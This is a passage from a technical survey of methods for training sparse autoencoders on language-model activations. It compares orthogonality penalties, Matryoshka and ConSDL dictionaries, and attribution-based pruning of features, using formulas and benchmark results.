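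Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise each feature for being close to its nearest neighbour. Comparing every pair of features at every training step would take too much compute, so they divide the features at random into $K$ chunks at each step and compare only within a chunk $C_k$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ort}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k} \Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\, j \ne i} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\Big)^2$$

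Their dictionaries have 65,536 features in eight chunks, so a given pair falls in the same chunk about one time in eight. Even in a version that saves compute by applying the penalty only at every fifth step, each pair falls in the same chunk about 6,000 times during training.

The penalty uses only the largest cosine for each feature, so it doesn't affect pairs that point in opposite directions. Miller and colleagues penalise the squared dot products of all pairs, which also pushes opposite pairs towards being perpendicular. Both penalties push near-copies apart only weakly, as does the classical penalty that Sigg and colleagues used.

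On layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, with 70 active features per token, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 0.354 in a BatchTopK SAE and 0.112 in OrtSAE. Random directions would give about 0.09. OrtSAE reconstructed only slightly less of the variance than the BatchTopK SAE (83.6% compared with 84.3%).

The lower cosine shows little more than that the penalty worked. The fall in the absorption rate, from 0.220 to 0.095, is better evidence of a benefit. Under full absorption, a specific feature's direction contains the general one, which gives a cosine of 0.71 in the two-concept example from the section on entanglement. The penalty discourages such overlap. But the real feature for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction for S, barely above chance, so the penalty would hardly affect it. This may be why some absorption remains.

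Korznikov and colleagues also found that 9% of OrtSAE's features were unique, compared with 1.5% of the BatchTopK SAE's. They counted a feature as unique if its cosine similarity with every feature in the other dictionary was below 0.2. But a random direction would almost always pass this test too, so some of the 9% may be noise instead of new concepts.

### Could the penalty separate directions that belong together?

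The main objection to these penalties is that the model itself may represent two concepts with similar directions. Suppose the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.7, and a penalty makes the learned directions perpendicular by turning each one by the same amount. A feature that fires alone then fails to reconstruct 14% of its concept's squared length. The SAE can avoid this error by also firing the second feature, at about 0.4 times the strength of the first, but then each feature responds to both concepts.

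The objection still stands even though OrtSAE loses little reconstruction accuracy. If the penalty only lowers the cosine from 0.7 to 0.4, the missing share is 3%, which adds almost nothing to the average error when the feature is rare.

Rare features are probably the most vulnerable to a uniform penalty. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *C²R* that such a penalty can push them off valid directions before they have settled. With 2,048 tokens per batch, a feature that fires once in a million tokens is active in about one batch in 490. The reconstruction loss corrects the feature's direction only in those batches, whereas OrtSAE's penalty applies whether or not the feature fires.

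Jin and colleagues therefore make the penalty depend on activations. Let $j(i)$ be the nearest neighbour of feature $i$, let $\rho_i$ be their cosine (or zero if it is negative), and let $\lVert \mathbf{f}_i \rVert$ be the length of the vector of feature $i$'s activations across the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert \mathbf{f}_i \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{f}_{j(i)} \rVert\big)$$

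The part in brackets is the group-sparsity penalty from the previous section, which discourages splitting. The factor $\rho_i^2$ limits the penalty to similar features. When Jin and colleagues removed this factor, or applied the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, reconstruction became much worse.

The formula protects rare features only partly, because it adds the two features' activations. A rare feature whose nearest neighbour is common still gets a strong push. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

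### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't penalise overlap. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, number the features and require the first few to reconstruct the input without the rest. If $\mathcal{M}$ is a list of increasing sizes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

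For Gemma 2 2B, the nested dictionary sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features contribute to all five reconstructions, so they tend to learn general concepts, while those after the first 30,720 contribute only to the full reconstruction and can specialise.

This discourages absorption. Suppose a general concept $\mathbf{t}_1$ and a specific concept $\mathbf{t}_2$ have perpendicular directions, with the general feature in the first block and the specific one in the last. The full dictionary reconstructs the input $\mathbf{t}_1 + \mathbf{t}_2$ exactly with or without absorption, but the first four reconstructions don't include the specific feature. If the general feature fires at $1 - \delta$, each of these four has a squared error of $1 + \delta^2$. Absorption therefore adds $4\delta^2$ to the loss, which is 4 for full absorption ($\delta = 1$) and almost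 nothing for slight absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues show the effect in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had both the specific features and a general one that also fired on these names.

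On Gemma 2 2B with 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one feature per first letter on average instead of three, but reconstructed 70% of the variance instead of 72%.

Nesting discourages duplicates only when they are in different blocks. Suppose two copies each carry half of an activation of 1. If only one copy is in the first block, the first reconstruction has a squared error of 0.25. If both are in the same block, every reconstruction is the same as it would be with a single feature. In the Gemma dictionary, 53% of the features are in the last block, so nesting does not discourage duplicates among them.

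Jin and colleagues compared four methods on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with an average of 100 active per token. The figures are averages over five training runs. Zeroing the layer damages the model's predictions, and the first row gives the share of that damage, measured by KL divergence, that the SAE's reconstruction undoes.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
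|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions preserved | 96.21% | 95.97% | 96.15% | 96.28% |
| Average cosine with nearest neighbour | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
| Absorption rate | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.066 ± 0.019 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption even though their directions overlapped more than those of OrtSAE and C²R, so a dictionary doesn't need the lowest overlap to keep its general features intact. The difference in absorption between C²R and OrtSAE is within the variation between runs, so this comparison doesn't show that adjusting the penalty for activations helps.

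Korznikov and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs explained less of the variance in model activations than OrtSAE did, with 81.1% versus 83.6% on Gemma 2 2B and 72.2% versus 76.2% on Llama 3 8B. However, the Matryoshka SAEs were better on both models at isolating an unwanted association, such as the one between gender and profession, so that researchers could remove it.

Both methods lengthen training only moderately. In Korznikov and colleagues' timings, a Matryoshka SAE took 15% longer to train than a BatchTopK SAE, and the faster version of OrtSAE took 11% longer. Using 64 chunks instead of eight cut OrtSAE's extra time to 4% but left more overlap. Bussmann and colleagues reported about 50% extra training time for their own method, the Matryoshka SAE, so the increase evidently depends on the set-up.

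### Denoising training

*Beyond Sparsity*, a poster by Pan, Wang and Lei, reports that only about 85% of features in a standard TopK SAE are unique. For example, two features both respond to words ending in "ing", with interpretability scores of 0.56 and 0.57. Duplicates like these can distort a dictionary's average score, because one easily described pattern counts twice. The poster doesn't define how similar two features must be to count as duplicates, so the 85% is hard to compare with other rates.

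Their remedy is to train the SAE on damaged inputs as well as intact ones. Dropout sets random entries of the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ to zero, which gives a damaged copy $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$, and the SAE has to reconstruct the original vector from both:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{x}) \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \beta\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) \rVert^2$$

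The new term doesn't penalise exact duplicates directly, because two copies that share an activation equally give the same reconstruction as one feature, whether or not the input is damaged. If dropout reduces duplication, it must do so indirectly, perhaps by making features depend on more of the input's entries.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M and found more diverse features on three measures. One of these, semantic volume, is the logarithm of a determinant computed from vectors that represent the features' descriptions. The determinant shrinks as the vectors become more alike. For two descriptions, semantic volume falls from about 0 when their vectors have a cosine similarity of 0 to log(1 − 0.81), or about −1.7, when the similarity is 0.9.

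The effect on interpretability is uncertain. In their abstract, Pan and colleagues describe the features as more interpretable, but in the poster they say only that interpretability scores did not get worse.

### Training a meta-SAE alongside the SAE

Leask and colleagues used a meta-SAE to break down a finished SAE's directions into more basic parts. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two together to discourage directions that break down easily. Let $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ be the meta-SAE's reconstruction of the direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. The main SAE's loss gains the term

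$$\lambda_2\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

which is largest when the meta-SAE reconstructs every direction perfectly. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE, which move its directions away from their current reconstructions, and five steps in which the meta-SAE catches up. The meta-SAE has only 1,800 features for 20,480 directions, so it has to find parts that many directions share.

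This penalty targets blends more than duplicates. Two identical directions have the same reconstruction, so the penalty moves both the same way and doesn't separate them.

Levinson trained SAEs on GPT-2 Large with nine combinations of $\lambda_2$ and $\sigma^2$. With the best combination, the average strength of the correlation between two features' firing was 7.5% lower than in an SAE trained alone. Reconstruction error was 9.3% higher, and the average interpretability score rose from 0.230 to 0.248.

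The 7.5% reduction may overstate the effect. The comparison SAE had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other SAEs trained alone averaged 0.00215, with very little variation between them. The jointly trained SAE averaged about 0.00210, about 2% below those four. Unless Levinson measured the four differently, most of the improvement comes from an unusually high baseline.

Levinson's examples also show how hard it is to say what counts as an improvement. The ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "let", with an interpretability score of 0.641. The joint SAE had three, for suggestions ("let's go", scoring 0.646), changes of topic ("let me now turn to", 0.273) and permission (0.497). Levinson counts this as separating blended meanings, but it could also be called feature splitting. On Gemma 2 9B, the joint SAE separated baked cookies from browser cookies, but it used two features with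 similar descriptions for browser cookies.

These experiments give some support to the objection that some directions belong close together. At the strongest penalty, reconstruction error rose by 13% to 20% and the correlation between features by 2.6% to 3.8%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing apart directions whose overlap reflected real structure in the data. That is plausible, but almost any penalty does damage if it is strong enough, and the experiment didn't identify which overlaps were real.

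### ConSDL

Choi and colleagues took a different approach in October 2026 with ConSDL, which replaces the SAE's encoder with sparse coding. Each training step has three parts:

1. Find nonnegative feature strengths for each input that minimise the squared error plus an L1 penalty.
2. Keep the features that came out active and refit their strengths without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage.
3. Hold the strengths fixed and update the directions, with a penalty on similar features that are active together.

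For each active feature, the third step finds the most similar feature active on the same input and applies a penalty if their cosine $s$ exceeds a margin $\mu$. The simplest penalty is $(s - \mu)^2$. Choi and colleagues use a logarithmic version that pushes two directions apart more strongly the closer they are, so it separates near-copies more effectively than OrtSAE's squared cosine.

The margin partly answers the objection, because the penalty ignores moderate overlap. For example, the five beer-related features in the first section kept cosine similarities of about 0.5 with each other. ConSDL also recovered the true directions almost perfectly in artificial data, but those directions were random and so nearly perpendicular. Testing the objection directly would require artificial data whose true directions overlap.

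### The usable fraction

In full, the usable fraction from the first section is

$$\text{usable fraction} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{dead}} + \bar{N}_{\text{dup}}}{M}$$

$N_{\text{dead}}$ is the number of features that fire on fewer than one input in a million. To count duplicates, Choi and colleagues group the remaining features so that every pair in a group has a cosine above a threshold, then count the features in groups of two or more. They repeat this at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and $\bar{N}_{\text{dup}}$ is the average of the four counts. An isolated pair with a cosine of 0.75 counts as two duplicates at 0.6 and 0.7 and none at 0.8 and 0.9, so it adds 1 to the average.

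The table shows what each part of ConSDL contributes, in dictionaries of 12,288 features.

| Version | CLIP: duplicates | CLIP: usable | Pythia-160M: duplicates | Pythia-160M: dead | Pythia-160M: usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding alone | 9,270 | 0.25 | 2,144 | 9,767 | 0.03 |
| With refitting | 5,564 | 0.55 | 3,191 | 0 | 0.74 |
| With similarity penalty | 56 | 1.00 | 239 | 8,652 | 0.28 |
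| With both | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

A count of duplicates can be misleading when many features are dead. On Pythia, sparse coding alone produced fewer duplicates than sparse coding with refitting, but only because most of its features were dead. About 85% of its live features were duplicates, compared with 26% with refitting.

The penalty removed almost all duplicates even though it applies only to features that are active together. This may not carry over to ordinary SAEs. In sparse coding, a feature's direction largely determines when it fires, so near-copies tend to fire together. In an SAE, two features can share a direction but have different encoder rows, like Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and possessives. Such pairs would rarely fire together, so the penalty would rarely affect them.

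### How duplicates inflate agreement between runs

Choi and colleagues measure how well two runs with different random seeds agree by matching their features one-to-one and averaging the cosines of the pairs. Duplicates can raise this average. Suppose A, B, C and D are perpendicular directions, and one run learns A, A, B and C while the other learns A, A, B and D. The average is 3/4, but it would be 2/3 if each run had only one copy of A.

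The effect was large enough to change a ranking. On CLIP, ConSDL without the similarity penalty had an agreement of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for the full method. Deduplicating at a threshold of 0.6 removed 41% of its features and lowered its agreement to 0.78, which eliminated the apparent advantage. On Pythia-160M, deduplicating lowered the agreement of the version without the penalty from 0.84 to 0.79, below the full method's 0.81.

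The next table compares ConSDL with other methods. Usable fraction and agreement are averages over 36 settings, which combine four small vision and language models, three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. The times are for the largest Pythia-160M dictionary and exclude the time spent running the language model.

| Method | Usable fraction | Agreement between runs | Training time per token (µs) | Encoding time per token (µs) |
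|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.14 |
| TopK | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.05 | 0.37 |
| BatchTopK | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.24 |
| Matryoshka | 1.00 | 0.53 | 2.02 | 0.24 |
| MP-SAE | 0.76 | 0.82 | 7.14 | 31.06 |
| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.84 | 10.45 | 8.22 |

ConSDL's advantage is that separate runs learn more similar features. BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs have equally high usable fractions and train five to seven times as fast. Reconstruction was similar across methods, and Choi and colleagues didn't measure absorption. Matryoshka SAEs agreed least between runs, which is consistent with the warning in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that nested training doesn't guarantee the same features in every run.

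*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced MP-SAE, which selects features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. MP-SAE is designed to tolerate overlap between features at the same level of a hierarchy. Its low usable fraction suggests that this tolerance may also allow duplicates, which may account for some of its high agreement.

Choi and colleagues found almost no dead or duplicate features in TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, which is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' figure of 85% unique features at a neighbouring layer of the same model. Pan and colleagues may have used a looser definition of a duplicate, or their SAEs may have differed in ways that produced more duplicates. Applying one definition to both sets of SAEs would settle whether ordinary TopK training leaves enough duplicates to need a remedy.

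## Can a small core be chosen by its effect on the model?

Scoring features by their effect on a model's predictions can identify a small set that stays useful when an SAE is retrained, but nobody has shown that such a set can replace the rest of the dictionary. The main attempt kept 197 features as a fixed core inside a dictionary of about 65,000. Its scoring rule ignores rare features, and such scores can miss features that matter only once others are removed.

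### Why activation size and firing rate can mislead

A pruning rule based on reconstruction error removes weak and rare features first. But a small part of the activation vector may strongly affect later layers, while a large part may have no effect. A feature can also fire on every example of a task without affecting the answer. For this reason, *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses firing patterns only to find candidate features, between 4 and 78 per task and type of SAE, and then deletes features to measure what they contribute.

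*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) shows that features with similar activations can have very different effects on the model. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting features that respond to a single token lowered the model's score for a target token, while deleting other features with similar activations on the same inputs had almost no effect on it. The test covered only that score, so the other features may still affect different predictions. Even so, the result is a reason not to dismiss token-specific features as trivial.

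### The gradient-times-activation score

Deleting features one at a time requires an extra run of the model for each feature. A cheaper score uses the gradient $\mathbf{g}$ of the model's next-token loss with respect to the activation vector. Deleting feature $i$ subtracts $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from that vector, so the loss changes by about $-f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}$. The attribution score is

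$$\text{score}_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g})$$

A negative score means the feature lowers the loss. Researchers who only want the size of the effect take the absolute value. One forward and one backward pass give the scores for all features.

Suppose that on one token the gradient is (0.01, 0.5), and two features with perpendicular directions are active.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
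| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Activation | 10 | 1 |
| Squared error added by deletion | 100 | 1 |
| Attribution score | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Feature A matters 100 times as much for reconstruction, but feature B has five times the effect on the loss.

The gradient can also come from a quantity other than the loss. In March 2024, Anthropic used the difference between the model's scores for "basketball" and "golf" after a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport. The feature with the highest attribution fired on words such as "layup" and "point guard".

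The score is a linear approximation, so it can fail when a feature's effect levels off. If the loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - f)$ and the feature fires at strength 3, the gradient and the score are both zero, yet deleting the feature raises the loss by 1. Duplicates also distort the scores, because two exact copies that split an activation equally also split its score, so each looks half as important as the concept they represent.

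### Distilled Matryoshka SAEs

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling use this score to find features that stay useful across repeated training. They start from a published Matryoshka SAE and select a first core from it. They then repeat a cycle of four steps:

1. **Train.** Train a new Matryoshka SAE in which the core takes part in every nested reconstruction.
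2. **Score.** Compute attribution scores for the core and the smallest nested group.
3. **Select.** Keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total score. This set is the next core.
4. **Restart.** Copy the selected features' encoder rows into a new SAE and freeze them. Reinitialise everything else, including all the biases, the whole decoder and every feature outside the core.

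To get one score per feature, they take the 99th percentile of its absolute attribution over the sampled tokens:

$$A_i = \text{99th percentile over tokens of } \lvert f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{g}) \rvert$$

If five features had scores of 50, 30, 12, 5 and 3, the 90% rule would keep the first three, whose scores add up to 92 out of 100.

Martin-Linares and Ling ran seven cycles on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens and dictionaries of about 65,000 features. The final core is the 197 features they selected in both of the last two cycles. They then used this core to train new SAEs at six levels of sparsity, again freezing its encoder rows.

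The 197 features are about 0.3% of the dictionary, and the rest is still there. The training loss doesn't require the core to reconstruct anything by itself, and Martin-Linares and Ling don't report how the model performs with only the core. The 90% in the selection rule is a share of the summed scores, not of the model's performance, and the sum covers only the features they scored. In the Matryoshka SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained at this width, the smallest group had 2,048 features. If the groups here are the same size, each cycle leaves about 97% of the dictionary unscored.

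A core feature's encoder row keeps its direction from one cycle to the next, but the feature gets a new bias and a new decoder direction, so its firing rate and its contribution to the reconstruction can change.

### How the core was selected

Because the score uses the 99th percentile, it depends partly on how often a feature fires. A feature that fires on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens has a 99th percentile of zero, so its score is zero however much it matters when it fires. This 1% cutoff is 10,000 times as high as the one Ge and colleagues used for pruning. The radiology feature for a raised hemidiaphragm, which fired on 0.03% of tokens, would score zero, and a feature for a hidden trigger phrase almost certainly would too.

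Being in the core also makes it easier for a feature to be selected again. During the cycles, core features can fire on any token without competing for a place among the active features, which helps them exceed the 1% cutoff. Surviving two cycles in a row is therefore weaker evidence than being selected in two independent runs, although reselection isn't automatic, since the core's membership changed in every cycle.

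As a control, Martin-Linares and Ling trained an SAE with a core of 197 random encoder directions. Training drove the random core's activity towards zero, whereas the distilled core stayed active. But we would expect almost any directions taken from a trained SAE to do better than random ones, so this result doesn't show that attribution selects better features than a simpler rule would. A more informative control would use 197 trained features chosen by firing rate, or at random from the smallest group.

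The core also depends on the training settings. In shorter tests with four cycles, many features carried over from one core to the next only when 160 or 320 features could be active per token. Few carried over at 20 to 80, and at 640 training broke down after the first cycle. There was no natural cutoff for the core's size. Reconstruction improved steadily as the share of attribution retained was raised from 10% to 100%, although the results at 90% and 100% were close.

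### Benchmark gains and losses

The new SAEs matched or beat ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The clearest gains were lower feature absorption and better results on RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. Automated interpretability scores fell sharply when the fewest features were active per token. Martin-Linares and Ling give these results only in graphs, without the exact numbers.

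In the main version, the core is exempt from the sparsity limit. The method lowers the limit for the remaining features in proportion to the core's share of the dictionary, but this share is so small that the limit falls by at most 2, from 640 to 638. The core can add up to 197 active features per token, so at a nominal limit of 20, most of the active features could belong to the core.

In a second version, the core had to compete for places like any other feature. This version followed the same overall trends, so exempting the core from competition is probably not the main cause of the gains. The remaining design difference from an ordinary Matryoshka SAE is the frozen encoder rows, but the ordinary SAEs came from SAEBench, so other differences in training might also contribute. Training an SAE in the same way without a core would separate these explanations.

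The main practical drawback is that finding the core takes seven rounds of training. After that, each new SAE takes as much compute to train as an ordinary one.

### Pruning for a single classification task

A researcher who needs features for only one task can prune much further. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing irrelevant features helps a classifier work on unfamiliar data. They used an SAE with about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B and picked the eight whose average activations differed most between the two classes. One language model described each feature, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. They then trained classifiers on the top one to eight features.

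One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with translated sentences as the unfamiliar data. A feature for mentions of living rooms ranked first, and one for scientific equipment ranked last. Reducing the classifier from eight features to one raised its AUC on the translated sentences by 0.024. The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On a second task, on logical entailment, the gain was 0.052.

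The third task was to identify politicians among historical figures. The paper reports that pruning increased the AUC by 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight features, so the AUC evidently fell. Even the two gains are uncertain, because with 300 test examples split evenly between the classes, the standard error of an AUC around 0.65 is about 0.03. Comparing two classifiers on the same examples usually reduces the error, though.

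The gains were also small compared with the drop in performance on unfamiliar data. The living-room feature had an AUC of 0.99 on ordinary examples and 0.64 on translated ones, because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Pruning can remove a misleading feature, but it can't make the remaining one respond to another language. The results also don't test whether attribution scores would choose better features, because Kantamneni and colleagues selected theirs by activation and description.

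### Features that matter only after a deletion

A score measured on the intact model can miss that two features back each other up. Suppose the loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - f_1 - f_2)$ and both features fire at strength 1. Both attribution scores are zero, and deleting either feature alone leaves the loss at 0, but deleting both raises it to 1. This interaction resembles the cross term in joint deletion, but it arises in the model's later layers, so it can occur even if the features' directions are perpendicular.

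*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a documented case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives someone a drink, the model predicts "Mary". Three attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, contribute much of this prediction. Removing all three only reduces the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

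A fully dormant backup can provably look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement made on each component in the intact model. To find backups, a researcher can measure each component's effect before and after removing the main ones, then rank components by how much their effect grows. This ranking identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact model. It works only if the researcher removes the right components first. Removing other sets of three heads damaged the model by a similar amount but gave an AUC of about 0.40.

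Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups are dormant. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal about whether a statement is true, with $\lambda = 1$ in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. The contribution of a later unit $r$ roughly followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

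Of the 81 later units they tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition, which looks like a backup switching on. The relationship stayed linear from 1 to −1, which is evidence against a sudden switch. But they chose units that write words related to truth or falsity, so the proportions may not be typical.

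Some of these units make the correct answer less likely in the normal model but, if Ahmad and colleagues are right, support it once the main signal is gone. A pruning rule that uses the sign of the score to remove harmful features first would delete these units, while a rule based on absolute scores is more likely to keep them. On either account, scores from the intact model become outdated as features are deleted, so researchers should recompute them after each round.

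Both studies examined parts of the language model itself, but SAE features also show signs of similar redundancy. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) took ten features in GPT-2 that each responded to a particular name and deleted them one at a time. Deleting a feature reduced the model's preference for the name it responded to by 0.67 on average and had almost no effect on other names. The paper concludes that the features contribute to the prediction but aren't necessary for it.

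In *AudioSAE* (2026), between 10 and 150 of 6,144 features captured most of the information needed for two-way classification of audio, such as telling clean speech from noisy speech, but removing the task information completely required suppressing about 2,000. So a small core can suffice for a task even when many features outside it carry some of the same information.

### Top-ranked features that depend on the training run

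Single-feature scores can also overrate features. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trace this to a few entries of the activation vector that take huge values on certain tokens. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, $\mathbf{v}$. An SAE can represent $\mathbf{v}$ with one feature or with several whose components in other directions cancel.

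For example, two features can each point 80 degrees away from $\mathbf{v}$, on opposite sides. To reconstruct a component of length 1 along $\mathbf{v}$, each must fire at strength 2.88. Deleting either one leaves a squared error of 8.3, because the other's sideways component is no longer cancelled, while deleting both leaves a squared error of only 1. Each feature therefore looks important when deleted alone, even though another training run could use a different pair.

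Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much deleting each one raised the model's loss, then checked whether the top 50 had matches in SAEs trained from other seeds. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 had a match, compared with 46.6% of the whole dictionary. In Gemma 2 2B, 87% of the top 50 had a match, compared with 58.1% of the whole dictionary, but the top-50 figure fell to 45.5% when they ranked features by gradient times activation instead.

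This result, from the same model at a nearby layer, is a reason to doubt that the 197-feature core is unique. Delisle and Tan selected features with a related score, but they summed it over tokens instead of taking a percentile and used smaller TopK SAEs. Martin-Linares and Ling don't report repeating the seven cycles from a different starting SAE, which would show how much of the core recurs.

For an existing SAE, Delisle and Tan recommend excluding from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with $\mathbf{v}$ is at least 0.01. This removed 0.7% to 3.9% of live features. Of the 50 highest-ranked features that remained, 77.5% to 96% had a match in other runs. In Pythia-1.4B, adjusting five features from the new top 50 also switched the model between "is" and "are" as intended 31.9% of the time, whereas adjusting five from the original top 50 never did.

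The excluded features should stay in the dictionary, because they matter as a group. In Qwen 2.5 7B, deleting 141 features that were unusually well aligned with $\mathbf{v}$ raised the average loss by 7.7 nats, so the probability of the correct token typically fell by a factor of more than 2,000.

### Dependence on the scoring data

An attribution score measures a feature's effect only on the text used to compute it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scored SAE features in Gemma 2 2B by comparing pairs of inputs. In each example, only about 10,700 to 31,100 features across the model's layers had nonzero scores, because a feature scores zero if its activation is the same on both inputs. A core chosen using scores from web text could therefore omit features needed for code or medical records.

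The choice of tokens also affects comparisons between SAEs. When Noël measured all six related SAEs at shared tokens, instead of where each one's features fired most strongly, the expected squared correlation between measurements on different sets of SAEs rose from 0.74 to 0.87. Using more text didn't solve the problem, because it added more tokens where the SAEs' strongest activations could differ. A percentile score has a similar weakness, since each SAE's activations determine which token sets the score.

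### Deleting features from a trained SAE

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, is the closest 2026 work to a direct pruning test. They trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their starting weights on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. A feature counted as stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

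They then deleted features from a trained SAE, put its reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured the next-token loss. Deleting unstable features raised the loss much less than deleting stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were deleted. Firing rates can't explain this, because stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the larger unstable set still accounted for about 1.6 times as many firings. Activation size might explain part of the difference, because more of the stable features had very large activations.

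Many of the unstable features responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. They are good candidates for deletion if the goal is to preserve average next-token loss, but damage to a rare behaviour would barely change that average. The unstable features occupied similar subspaces in different SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs capture the same real content but divide it among features differently. Deleting all of these features could therefore lose more than their weak individual effects suggest.

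Gerasimov and colleagues also built a dictionary from the features that recurred most often across runs, after removing near-copies, and trained it briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

| Measure (higher is better) | Ordinary SAE | Built from recurring features |
|---|---|---|
| Classification with one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 |
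| Removing an unwanted association | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

This dictionary also had 16,384 features, so the experiment shows that recurring features can replace unstable ones but doesn't test whether a smaller dictionary would work as well.
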